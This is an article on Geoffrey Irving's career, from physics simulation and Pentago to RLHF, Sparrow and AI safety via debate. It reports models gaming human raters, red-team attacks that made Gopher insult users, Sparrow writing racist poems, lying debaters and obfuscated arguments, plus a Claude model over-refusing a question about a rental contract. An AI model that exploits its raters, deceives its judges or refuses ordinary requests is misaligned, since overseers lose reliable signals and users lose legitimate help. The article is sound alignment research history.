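# Geoffrey Irving: his career and work, from physics simulation to AI alignment

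## Who Geoffrey Irving is, and his work in simulation

Geoffrey Irving is a computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even in situations they did not foresee. He is chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit research organisation, originally called Sequent, that he co-founded in June 2026. It studies how to align superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him that year, introduced him as one of the few people to have worked on "the full stack of AI safety", from theory to experiments on production models to a post in government. Earlier, he spent about a decade writing programs that simulate flesh, cloth and water.

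Most of his AI work concerns language models, neural networks that developers train to predict text and usually train further to answer questions or carry out tasks. Some of this further training uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare outputs, a second model learns from their comparisons to score outputs, and the language model then learns to produce outputs that score well. Resolution's founding post, with Irving as first author, credits him with an important early role in establishing the technique. RLHF needs people who can tell good outputs from bad ones. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that still work when a task is too hard for a person to check unaided. One such method is debate, which Irving proposed.

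The dates below from 2023 onwards come from Irving's own account, *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026). The list of teams he led comes from LawZero's short biography, *Geoffrey Irving*, and the order of his early jobs comes from Wellfound's recruitment profile, *Geoffrey Irving*. According to TIME's profile, *Geoffrey Irving* (2024), he had worked in the AI industry for eight years, so he would have started around 2016.

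- About 2003 to June 2007: doctorate in computer science at Stanford University, with an affiliation to Pixar Animation Studios by 2006.
- The years after that: Pixar, D. E. Shaw Research, Weta Digital and Otherlab (where he was in 2014), and a start-up of his own, Eddy Systems.
- About 2016 to December 2023: Google Brain, where he co-led a group on theorem proving with neural networks; then OpenAI, as head of the Reflection Team; then DeepMind, as head of the Scalable Alignment Team.
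- April 2024 to 2026: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, first as Research Director and then as Chief Scientist.
- From June 2026: Resolution.

### Stanford and the film studios

Irving's adviser at Stanford was Ron Fedkiw, a mathematician by training whose group published in both computational physics and computer graphics. According to Stanford University, Fedkiw has won two Academy Awards and consulted for the effects company Industrial Light + Magic for over 19 years. The group kept its algorithms in a shared simulation library, PhysBAM. In his thesis, *Methods for the Physically Based Simulation of Solids and Fluids* (2007), Irving lists 21 other people who were then developing PhysBAM and thanks John Anderson and others in Pixar's research group.

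Irving has screen credits on three Pixar films, *Ratatouille*, *WALL·E* and *Up*, and on *Tintin*, which Weta Digital animated. LawZero describes his work at Pixar, Weta Digital, D. E. Shaw Research (a laboratory that simulates molecules) and Otherlab (an engineering company in San Francisco) as computational physics and geometry. One of the geometry papers listed under *Selected papers* on his site addresses a problem in programs that must decide, for example, which side of a line a point lies on. Such a program finds the answer from the sign of a polynomial, which fails when the polynomial is exactly zero. The paper's scheme shifts the input by an infinite series of infinitesimal amounts, so that the sign is always defined and the same input always gives the same sign.

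The thesis opens by comparing simulation for film with simulation for engineering. Engineers want a result that converges, so they work on simple cases and refine the mesh until the problem areas disappear. A film needs many wrinkles, each resolved with one or two elements, but its cloth can be somewhat too stiff. Film simulations therefore routinely run at coarse resolutions where numerical schemes break down, and a good part of Irving's work at Stanford was developing schemes that work reliably at that resolution.

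### Elements that turn inside out

The clearest case is *Invertible Finite Elements For Robust Simulation of Large Deformation* (Irving, Teran and Fedkiw, 2004). The program divides a solid into a mesh of small tetrahedra called finite elements. It tracks the positions of their corners and treats each element as stretching uniformly. It computes a stress from the change in each element's shape, then uses the stress to calculate the forces on the corners and the forces to calculate where the corners move next. The rule that relates change in shape to stress is called the constitutive model, and it makes simulated rubber behave differently from simulated muscle.

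A collision can push one corner of a tetrahedron through the opposite face, turning the element inside out and giving it negative volume. Real matter never does this, so constitutive models have no meaning for inverted elements, and a standard simulation fails as soon as a single tetrahedron inverts. Inversion can happen even when nothing has gone wrong earlier in the simulation. When an object's bulging surface is pushed inwards, a triangle that spans the bulge has to flip, even if every corner is exactly where the true continuous material would put it.

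A triangle in the plane is enough to show the repair. (The numbers here are a made-up illustration; the formulas are the paper's.) Let the corners at rest be (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and let a collision drive the top corner down through the base to (0, −0.2). Write the two edges that leave the first corner as the columns of a matrix, $D_m$ at rest and $D_s$ now. The deformation is

$$F = D_s D_m^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

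Its determinant is −0.2, and the negative sign is the mark of an inverted element.

Textbook methods usually then compute the Green strain, $\tfrac12(F^TF - I)$. Squaring $F$ loses the sign, so a corner 0.2 above the base gives the same strain as a corner 0.2 below it. The St. Venant-Kirchhoff model is a common choice built on this strain. With stiffness constants $\mu = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, it gives a force of 0.096 downwards on the displaced corner, towards the triangle's mirror image, so the element settles inside out. Another classical model, the neo-Hookean, avoids this by requiring infinite energy to flatten an element, but then the forces grow without limit, the equations become very stiff, and the simulation cannot handle cases where an element should flip.

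Irving and his co-authors instead factor the deformation into a rotation, a pure stretch and another rotation:

$$F = U \hat F V^T,$$

where $\hat F$ is diagonal and its entries are the stretches. This is almost the standard singular value decomposition. The difference is in the signs. The standard version makes every stretch positive or zero, which for an inverted element means hiding a mirror reflection inside $U$ or $V$. But a material does not behave the same way after a reflection, so the physics computed in that frame is wrong. The paper requires $U$ and $V$ to be true rotations and puts the minus sign on the smallest stretch. The reasoning is geometric: one can turn an inverted tetrahedron right side out by moving any one corner back across the opposite face, and the corner nearest its face has the least distance to go.

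In the example both rotations are trivial and the stretches are 1 and −0.2. The simplest stress rule in the paper is linear in the stretches,

$$\hat P = 2\mu(\hat F - I) + \lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(\hat F - I)\,I,$$

which here gives a stress of 0 sideways and −2.4 vertically. The forces on the corners are then

$$G = U \hat P V^T B_m,$$

where $B_m$ depends only on the shape at rest, so the program can compute it once and store it. For this triangle $B_m = -\tfrac12 I$, and the force on the displaced corner is 1.2 *upwards*, back through the base and towards its proper place. With the usual all-positive convention the same formula would have pushed the corner down with a force of 0.8. If the triangle had also been spinning, $U$ would have absorbed the turn and the stretches would be unchanged.

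The method is general because it doesn't require the linear rule. In the diagonal frame, a constitutive model becomes a curve relating stretch to stress, and one can extend that curve smoothly past zero into the inverted region for any material. For a material with a grain, such as muscle, the program rotates the fibre direction by $V$, and the rest of the method is unchanged. Similar techniques had worked for networks of springs, and the thesis describes the 2004 method as the first to extend them to arbitrary constitutive models.

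The demonstrations deliberately subject simulated objects to extreme deformation. In one, a soft Buddha statue passes between rigid interlocking gears, and in a typical frame about 29,000 of its 357,000 tetrahedra (8 per cent) are inside out. In another, a torus collapses into a puddle when its strength is set to zero and springs back when the strength is restored. In a simulation of arm muscles, errors in the recorded joint motion briefly crush parts of the mesh, but the simulation continues.

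The method alters the physics to keep the program running. Irving and colleagues defend this by arguing that constitutive models lose their accuracy long before an element inverts, because hardly anyone can measure a material under such extreme compression, and that the altered model is identical to the original nearly everywhere. That defence seems right for film, but it is weaker for engineering, since the paper shows only that simulations keep running and look plausible, without comparing them to a physical experiment, and its simplest damping rule does not conserve angular momentum. The program also guesses which stretch to make negative for each element separately, and Irving concedes in his thesis that the method does not always turn every element right side out. It does guarantee finite, usable forces for any configuration of the mesh, and by 2007 it had been used to simulate faces,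 skin for virtual surgery, and elastic characters in films.

### Water, volume and friction

In a full three-dimensional simulation of a lake, most of the computation goes to water that nobody sees. A height field, which records only how high the water stands at each point, needs less computation but cannot show a breaking wave. Irving, Guendelman and colleagues (2006) combined the two methods in *Efficient Simulation of Large Bodies of Water*. Near the surface, they used small uniform cells and a full solver for the Navier-Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow. Below that, they used tall, thin cells that reach down to the bottom, and within each cell the pressure varies linearly with depth. Because the tall cells are narrow, the simulation can still account for the shape of the river bed.

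How deep the detailed layer must be depends on the flow. The paper tests this with three balls splashing into a tank. Simulating the full depth in detail took 250 seconds per frame. Simulating a quarter of the depth in detail took 116 seconds and looked much the same. Using a sixteenth took 59 seconds, but the splash was visibly wrong.

The next year, in *Volume Conserving Finite Element Simulations of Deformable Models*, Irving, Schroeder and Fedkiw simulated materials such as flesh, which change shape easily but hardly change volume. If every tetrahedron must keep its own volume, the mesh has too little freedom to move, a problem called locking. Their method instead conserves volume around each corner of the mesh. There are far fewer corners than tetrahedra, so the object can still bend. In the thesis, an elastic sphere dropped on the ground stayed within 1 per cent of its correct volume,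 but lost over 15 per cent with standard forces. Making the standard material nearly incompressible cut the loss to 2 per cent, but the sphere then locked.

Results like that one can be checked against a known answer, in this case the sphere's true volume, rather than judged by whether they look plausible. In his thesis, Irving checks a new treatment of friction the same way. The equations for a single particle sliding down an inclined plane can be solved by hand, and the new method reproduces the exact motion, while the earlier one makes the particle accelerate too fast. Irving says he looked for schemes that are exact in special cases for this reason. Such a match shows that the program solves the equations correctly in that case, but not that its simulation of a collapsing pile of forty rubber rings is right. Irving acknowledges that serious faults often went unnoticed in simple tests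 and appeared only in the largest examples. He concluded that relaxing mathematical rigour for a while is a useful way to find methods, and that one can often recover the rigour afterwards.

### Pentago

While at Otherlab, Irving strongly solved the board game Pentago, meaning he computed the result of perfect play from every position (*Pentago is a First Player Win*, Irving, 2014). Two players take turns placing a stone on a six-by-six board and then rotating one of its four square quadrants by a quarter turn, and five in a row wins. With perfect play, the first player wins with any opening move except a corner, which leads to a tie.

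Pentago has 3,009,081,623,421,558 positions, counting rotations and reflections of a board as one. That is 660 times as many as in any game strongly solved before it. The program worked backwards from boards holding 35 stones, using those results to solve every board with 34, and so on down to the empty board. Quadrant turns multiply the number of possible moves by eight, so the program handled all 256 ways of turning a board's quadrants as a single object, which cut the average number of moves to consider from 97.3 to 12.2.

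The other obstacle was memory, because two neighbouring layers of the calculation needed 213 terabytes at the peak before compression. Irving kept them in working memory because moving them to and from disk would have been much slower. The main run used 98,304 threads of Edison, a Cray supercomputer at a US Department of Energy centre, for four hours until it hit its time limit. Two smaller jobs then finished the early positions.

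Irving ran the full calculation only once, so the paper includes a section on why the result should be trusted. He tested the complicated routines against simpler ones that do the same job. He also compared the backward program with an ordinary forward search, and used the same search to check large random samples from the main run, for boards with 20 or more stones. Any remaining software fault in the parallel code would have to affect only a small set of positions. An undetected memory or network error would require three simultaneous failures, which he judged less likely than a bug.

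None of this rules out a rare error, and Irving knew of no easy way to rule one out other than rerunning or rewriting the whole computation. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources they require, explains why. Solving pentago belongs most naturally to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly a vast amount of time. Gomoku, a closely related five-in-a-row game, is among the hardest problems in that class. Problems in the class NP have short proofs that a computer can check quickly whenever the answer is yes. Unless the two classes are the same, there is probably no such proof that the first player wins at pentago.

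## Experiments with neural networks at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind

Irving joined Google Brain, Google's research group for neural networks, around the time it released TensorFlow, a software library for building and training them. A 2015 white paper on the library lists him among its 40 authors, so he had probably joined by then. The names are in alphabetical order and don't show which parts he wrote. His website, naml.us, lists that paper and a second one about TensorFlow. The library is still in use, though much research has moved to the newer libraries PyTorch and JAX.

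### Choosing facts for a theorem prover

At Google Brain, Irving co-led N2Formal, a group that applied neural networks to mathematical proof. An automated theorem prover combines a conjecture with known facts until it reaches a proof or runs out of time. Every extra fact multiplies the possible combinations, so a prover that receives a whole library of mathematics soon has too many to search. Premise selection is the task of choosing the few facts that are likely to help.

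*DeepMath* (Alemi, Chollet and colleagues, 2016) trained neural networks to choose the premises for a proof. Irving and Christian Szegedy, also at Google, were among its six authors. As far as they knew, nobody had applied deep learning to theorem proving on a large scale before. They used the Mizar Mathematical Library, about 58,000 theorems that people have written out in a form a computer can check. Earlier researchers had combined 14 methods to prove 40 per cent of them automatically, and the provers of the time could have proved at least 56 per cent with a perfect choice of premises.

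One network converts the conjecture, character by character, into a list of numbers. A second does the same for a candidate premise. A third takes both lists and outputs the probability that the premise is useful for proving the conjecture. The program repeats this for every earlier statement in the library and ranks the statements by probability. It can store the lists of numbers, so it processes each statement only once.

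Rare symbols were difficult to handle because 60 per cent of the words in the library occur fewer than ten times. A second-stage network therefore represented each symbol by the numbers the first stage had computed for the symbol's definition. Training also needed good counterexamples, so a side process kept looking for useless premises that the network ranked highly and fed them back as mistakes to correct. This doubled the number of theorems proved from the top 16 premises.

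The prover received the 16 best-ranked premises, then 32, and so on up to 1,024, until it found a proof. The best combination of networks led to proofs for 67.9 per cent of about 2,700 test theorems. An older method, which compared theorems by hand-designed features, reached 65.1 per cent. The gain was small, but the networks led to proofs of some theorems that the older method missed. Two networks together proved 69.8 per cent, while one network and the older method together proved 74.25 per cent. All the methods combined reached 80.9 per cent.

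These percentages overstate how well all the systems would do on the whole library, because every test theorem was one that automated provers had already proved. On the remaining 25,000 or so theorems, two of the networks led to 823 new proofs, about 3 per cent.

In *Deep Network Guided Proof Search*, Loos, Irving and colleagues (2017) put a network inside the prover to help choose which intermediate result to work on next. Scoring one candidate with the network took as long as hundreds or thousands of the prover's ordinary steps, so the network guided only the first phase of each search, alternating with the prover's own rules of thumb. These faster rules then guided the rest of the search. This method proved 7.36 per cent of the theorems that automated provers had previously failed to prove, and raised the share of the library with automatic proofs from 56 to 59 per cent.

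The DeepMath paper lists its authors as equal contributors, and Irving is the second of four authors on the later paper. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Theorem Proving* (2024) calls DeepMath seminal and describes how researchers went on to select premises with graph networks and pretrained language models. *Graph Sequence Learning for Premise Selection* (2023) still used DeepMath's data as a benchmark. By 2026, researchers aimed to do far more than fill gaps in a library. Resolution's founding post cites research mathematics by general-purpose AI models, including the refutation of Paul Erdős's conjecture about unit distances.

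### RLHF at OpenAI

Irving worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2019 and led its Reflection Team. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *16 - Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, he explained why he turned to language. He and his colleagues Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had been devising safety methods in which people and machines talk through a problem, but they had only thought experiments and toy mathematical models to go on. To test the methods, they needed machines that could use language.

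They also needed a way to train a machine on human judgement. Christiano, Jan Leike and four others had published one in 2017 in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which trained deep networks on simple simulated tasks. Irving was not an author, but he co-authored a 2018 follow-up on Atari games. In 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, with Irving as last author, applied the method to a pretrained language model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The team started from a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

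In the first step of the procedure, the language model receives a text $x$, perhaps a news article, and writes four outputs, such as summaries. A person picks the best. In an earlier version, labellers gave marks from 1 to 10, but two good labellers often used the scale differently, and their marks drifted as the model improved.

Next, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each output $y$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the scores imply a probability that a person will pick output $b$:

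$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}}.$$

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If one output scores one point higher than three others that are tied, for example, the model gives it about a 48 per cent chance of being chosen.

The language model then practises. It writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Nobody has to read these outputs, which is why the method is affordable: the model went through two million practice rounds on at most 60,000 human judgements. But the reward model is reliable only for text similar to what it saw in training, and a language model that chases its score alone soon leaves that range. Without a restraint, the sentiment model produced strings such as "easily easily easily". Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty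 for drifting from the original model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability that the original model would write $y$, $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. They used $\beta = 0.1$ for news summaries. At that setting, a summary that has become 22,000 times more likely loses one point, which is one standard deviation of the reward on the original model's outputs. This is stricter than it sounds, because a 22,000-fold increase spread evenly over a summary of 75 tokens (words or pieces of words) raises the probability of each token by only about 14 per cent.

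Finally, people compare outputs from the improved model, and the reward model is trained again on the enlarged set of comparisons. This repetition made a difference for summaries but not for the simpler tasks.

Those simpler tasks were to continue a passage of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. After the model was trained on 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88 per cent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 per cent for description.

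Training the model to summarise took 60,000 human comparisons. Labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people, by 96 per cent to 4 on Reddit posts and 84 to 16 on news articles. Yet they slightly preferred a trivial program that copied the first three sentences of the source to the trained model. The model also mostly copied, taking 71 per cent of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98 per cent in its news summaries whole from the source, but it skipped greetings and other preamble.

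Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none against copying, and copied sentences are usually true. When the researchers checked 30 of the trained model's news summaries, 29 were accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the original model. The second is that some labellers probably judged accuracy by checking for copying, which is quick, and so the model learned to copy. Only the second explains why labellers ranked copies above good human summaries. The problem had been hard to notice because the researchers collected judgements continuously during training. Even careful judges found the task ambiguous. When choosing the best of four summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time and with the hired labellers only around 40 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent.

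One accident showed that the procedure optimizes for whatever reward it is given. A code change reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the model learned to produce text that would get the lowest ratings, while still writing fluent English. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

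RLHF became standard practice, and Resolution described it in a 2026 post as today's primary alignment technique. Developers have modified the method. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) fits the language model to the comparisons without reinforcement learning, and matched or beat the older method in the paper's tests. According to Irving's interview with 80,000 Hours, the leading companies now also have models criticise their own work and train them to have a particular character.

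### Gopher, GopherCite and Sparrow

At DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, Irving led the Scalable Alignment Team and, according to a forum post by Irving, some of the laboratory's technical work on the safety of artificial general intelligence. The work there needed a strong language model. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) described Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. They tested it and smaller models in the same family on 152 tasks. Gopher outperformed earlier language models on about 81 per cent of the tasks that allowed a comparison. Increasing model size helped most with reading comprehension and fact-checking and least with logic and mathematics.

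Gopher could hold a conversation when prompted with a sample of polite dialogue, but its answers were unreliable. In one exchange it answered that South America has no French-speaking countries, gave the value of $e^{i\pi}+1$ as 2 (it is 0), and then stated that it had no uncertainty about its answers. DeepMind's next model, Chinchilla, soon outperformed it at a quarter of the size.

The false answers are a problem for RLHF as well as for users, because a rater who doesn't know the answer cannot reward the right one. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, tried to make the rater's job easier. Their system, GopherCite, sends a question to Google Search, reads the resulting pages, and writes an answer with a quotation from one of them. While the model writes the quotation, the software allows only text that appears verbatim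 in the source, so the model cannot invent it. The system drafts up to 64 answers and shows the one that its reward model scores highest.

Raters judged whether each answer was a reasonable reply and whether the quotation supported it. GopherCite met both tests on 80 per cent of 115 short factual questions and 67 per cent of 121 questions that asked for an explanation. Answers and evidence selected by people scored 83.5 per cent on the factual set, a gap within the margin of error for so few questions. When GopherCite could reply "I don't know" to the 30 per cent of questions with the lowest scores, its results rose to about 90 and 80 per cent. On the factual questions, the best version was trained without reinforcement learning. It learned only by imitating good examples, and the reward model then chose among its drafts.

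A supported answer can still be false. Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters found 59 per cent of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22 per cent were true. Gopher without quotations gave true answers 31 per cent of the time, though it more often avoided giving an informative answer. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Requiring a quotation encourages such errors, because hardly any pages state that Red Bull does not give you wings, which leaves nothing to quote for a true answer. The system also treated whatever pages the search returned as reliable, and a single quotation can be cherry-picked. Irving told AXRP that the plan was for an opposing model to answer with quotations of its own. Assistants that search the web and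 link to their sources have since become everyday products.

He was also last author on a project led by Ethan Perez that used Gopher to find its own failures. One copy wrote questions in bulk, another answered them, and a classifier flagged the offensive answers. The questions got the model to insult the user and recite discriminatory jokes. Irving's main lesson was that finding failures this way is not very hard.

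*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) introduced Sparrow, a dialogue system built on Chinchilla that combined quotations, attacks and RLHF. Its main novelty was a list of 23 written rules, such as not to make threats, offer financial advice or claim to have feelings. Raters saw one rule at a time, tried to talk the model into breaking it, and recorded whether it had. This left less to each rater's interpretation than a general question such as "is this harmful?" The researchers trained one reward model to predict broken rules and others to predict which replies people preferred, then used both kinds to train Sparrow.

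When Sparrow gave evidence, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78 per cent of the time. When people tried to make it break a particular rule, it did so in 8 per cent of conversations, much less often than versions without this training. That figure covers only the rules and attackers in the study, and Glaese and colleagues said the list of rules would need substantial expansion before real use. Judging conversations one at a time also misses faults that appear only across many, and the researchers found that the training could make some social biases worse.

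AI companies still use written rules. Irving said in 2026 that OpenAI trains its models on a large number of them, while Anthropic, which makes Claude, relies more on explaining good character and keeps only a few firm rules.

### How much credit is his

Resolution's founding post credits Irving with an early role in establishing RLHF and with having "led teams building the first LLMs at DeepMind" (large language models). Irving is the post's first author, so both claims are partly his own account of his work.

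Irving helped develop RLHF, but it would be wrong to call him its inventor. He was a senior author on the 2019 paper that applied the method to pretrained language models, although Daniel Ziegler and Nisan Stiennon share first authorship and Christiano is the contact author. At DeepMind he was an author of GopherCite and Sparrow, which developed the method further. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* introduced him as a co-author of "the original RLHF paper", but that description fits the 2017 paper by Christiano and others better. Menick and colleagues trace the general idea of learning from human preferences back more than a decade before their own work. Another group, under Florian Böhm, also trained a summariser on human evaluations in 2019.

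The claim that Irving "led teams" at DeepMind is accurate for GopherCite and for his job as head of the Scalable Alignment Team, but it is harder to confirm for Gopher. Irving and Nat McAleese supervised the GopherCite project, and Irving wrote the first prototype of the software that keeps quotations exact. Gopher's paper has 80 authors, with Jack Rae first and Irving last, a position that often marks a senior researcher. Its contribution statement lists Irving among six people who designed the model and its training, and among nine who advised on the research. It also credits him and Trevor Cai with low-precision training, which saves memory by storing numbers less exactly. The statement shows that Irving was one of several senior contributors, but it names no overall leader and lists Rae under more of the practical headings.

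### Tasks that people cannot judge

In the experiments from 2019 onwards, human raters supplied both the training signal and most of the evaluation results. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who trained it, since a good result shows only that the model has learned what those people reward. Whenever the ratings differed from real quality, someone with better information could see it. The researchers could read the articles and notice the copying, and TruthfulQA came with an answer key. On a task that nobody can check, the ratings might look just as good, and no one would notice that they differed from real quality.

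Good behaviour might still carry over to such tasks. Irving recalls Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, sketching that view on a blackboard at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. On this view, if a model is trained on good behaviour and scaled up, the behaviour will generalise. Irving trusts generalisation less, partly because of Sparrow, which had learned fairly well to avoid racist statements when it answered factual questions. After the team trained it on some poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems.

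Tom Reed, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, objected that Sparrow was a weak model and that a more capable one would surely make the connection. Irving replied that current models still generalise badly at times, and mentioned a recent Claude model that had refused a question about his rental contract as a possible cyberattack. That refusal shows excessive caution, which is weak evidence for the danger he has in mind. His comparison with Go is a better argument. A Go program that trains against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one. A model that trains against human raters could similarly learn to exploit their mistakes once it is capable enough, and greater ability would make that easier.

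Neither side can settle the question with Gopher or Sparrow, because both models were far too weak to outperform a careful human judge in every area. Irving hoped to strengthen the judge through debate, a method he had already described in writing a year before the summarisation experiment.

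## Theory: debate as a way to supervise AI

A rater who cannot find the flaw in an answer may still recognise it when someone else points it out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) based a training method on this observation in *AI safety via debate*. One AI answers a question, a second looks for flaws in the answer, and the first can challenge any flaw the second claims to find. They came to the method while trying to understand amplification, Christiano's idea of having a person answer a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for an AI.

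### The game

1. Two AI systems, here Alice and Bob, receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, under an instruction such as "choose whoever said the most useful true thing".
5. One side's win is the other's loss, and training makes each side better at winning.

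In the paper's example, Alice and Bob answer a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no good reply, Bob wins.

The debate followed one line of argument and did not list the merits of the two places. It is evidence about the points left out only if both sides chose their strongest replies. If Alice had switched her answer to Hawaii, she should have lost, because Bali was already enough to rebut Alaska. The debate is needed only in training, and afterwards developers can use the opening answer alone. They can also save human time by training a model to predict the judge's decisions, as in RLHF.

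Supervising AI through debate depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If this holds, honesty is the best strategy for both sides. Irving and colleagues treat it as an empirical claim that could hold for some questions and judges but not others.

### Why one line of argument might be enough

Their theoretical support comes from complexity theory. Replace the judge with a fast program $H$. Alone, $H$ can answer only easy questions. If an AI may offer a piece of evidence $x$ for $H$ to check, the program can decide any question in NP, the class whose "yes" answers have short checkable proofs. If a second AI may then offer a rebuttal $y$, the answer to question $q$ is "yes" when

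$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y) = 1,$$

that is, when Alice has a statement that survives every reply. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". When the number of turns can grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, the game reaches PSPACE, which nearly all complexity theorists believe is far larger than NP. The theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE there is a fast judge under which perfect play gives the right answer.

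Pentago shows why this is plausible. Irving had no short proof that the first player wins, but two perfect players could demonstrate it in one game to a spectator who knew only the rules.

Counting primes shows the same thing for a question that isn't a game. This example applies the paper's method to small numbers chosen for illustration. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She must also say how many lie in each half of that range. She says four up to 8, which is true, and three from 9 to 16, where there are really two. Bob points to the upper half. Alice splits it again, claiming one prime in 9–12 and two in 13–16, and Bob points to 13–16. After two more splits, Alice is left claiming that 15 is prime, which the judge can disprove by dividing 15 by 3. For the primes up to a trillion, about 40 splits would be enough.

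This works only if Bob knows the true counts. The theorem sets no limit on the debaters' computing power, and the theorist can choose the judge. Irving and colleagues therefore call these results analogies.

### Six pixels

In the paper's one experiment, the judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. The debaters saw the whole digit. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They could not misreport a pixel, but the liar could choose misleading ones.

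| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side wins, liar may change its claim | Honest side wins, liar must commit to one claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit in advance accounted for about two-thirds of the gain with four pixels and about half with six. When the liar still won, it was mostly by passing off another digit as an 8 or a 9. This was probably because players could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so the honest player could not point to the blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

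A search program with full access to the judge chose these untrained debaters' moves, trying 10,000 continuations each time. The result therefore applies to nearly perfect play against one simple judge, and does not show whether training would produce such play.

### Testing the judge

Much of Irving and colleagues' paper discusses reasons debate might fail, including several that concern its human judges. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion, which is known as belief bias. Judges may also have to check a step in a proof without understanding its terms. Some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence, but a debate examines only one piece.

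The team had built a website where two people argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each can reveal one pixel to a human judge. In informal play, the team found lying extremely difficult. They also noted that someone could accept this for cats and dogs and still doubt that debate works for complex moral questions.

Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell addressed the problem in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They proposed experiments with people as both debaters and the judge, because language models could not yet sustain a serious argument. Designing these experiments well takes skills that social scientists have and machine learning researchers mostly lack. The experiments could also show, before anyone relied on the method, whether honest human debaters could beat dishonest ones.

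*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports an experiment of this kind. Human debaters could read a long passage that the judge could not see. Judges reached the right answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate, and 74 per cent after hearing a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. This supports the 2018 claim for questions where an honest debater could find the relevant part of the passage and quote it.

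### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a failure that had occurred in practice, called an obfuscated argument. This is a false argument with so many steps that neither the judge nor the opposing debater can find the flaw. Their standard example again concerns primes, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues work through it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025).

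Alice and Bob are debating whether a huge number is prime. The number is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that her argument is wrong but can't tell which range to attack. If he picks a range without a factor, Alice's claim about that range is true and she wins. Asking Alice where the flaw is doesn't help, because she doesn't know either.

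The judge has no good rule for such cases. Accepting every argument in which Bob cannot find a flaw rewards obfuscation, while rejecting them all excludes honest arguments that are simply long. In a forum comment, Irving distinguished this from milder cases, such as a request for the best item of some kind, where more thinking gradually turns up better answers. In those cases, one can give Bob more computing power and see whether the result changes. With factoring, there is "an extremely wide gap" between having nothing and having a factor, so making Bob moderately stronger does not help.

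### Writing the whole argument out

The first reply came from Google DeepMind, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), which dropped the assumption that an honest debater has unlimited computing power. The paper proved that if a procedure relying on human judgement could settle a question in $T$ steps, there is a debate in which the honest side needs only about $T \log T$ steps and the human makes a constant number of judgements, however large $T$ is. The honest side has the advantage even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The result also covers procedures that involve chance, which the 2018 protocol handled badly because a liar could choose "random" events that were each plausible but absurd together.

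The drawback is that the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form that a human could check, even though the human will look at only a small part. For a large piece of software, that means documenting how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This leaves no room for obfuscation, but it loses the advantage of the prime-counting debate, in which nobody had to write out the trillion checks. The theorem doesn't help with questions whose full argument is too long even for an AI to write.

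### Putting a probability on each step

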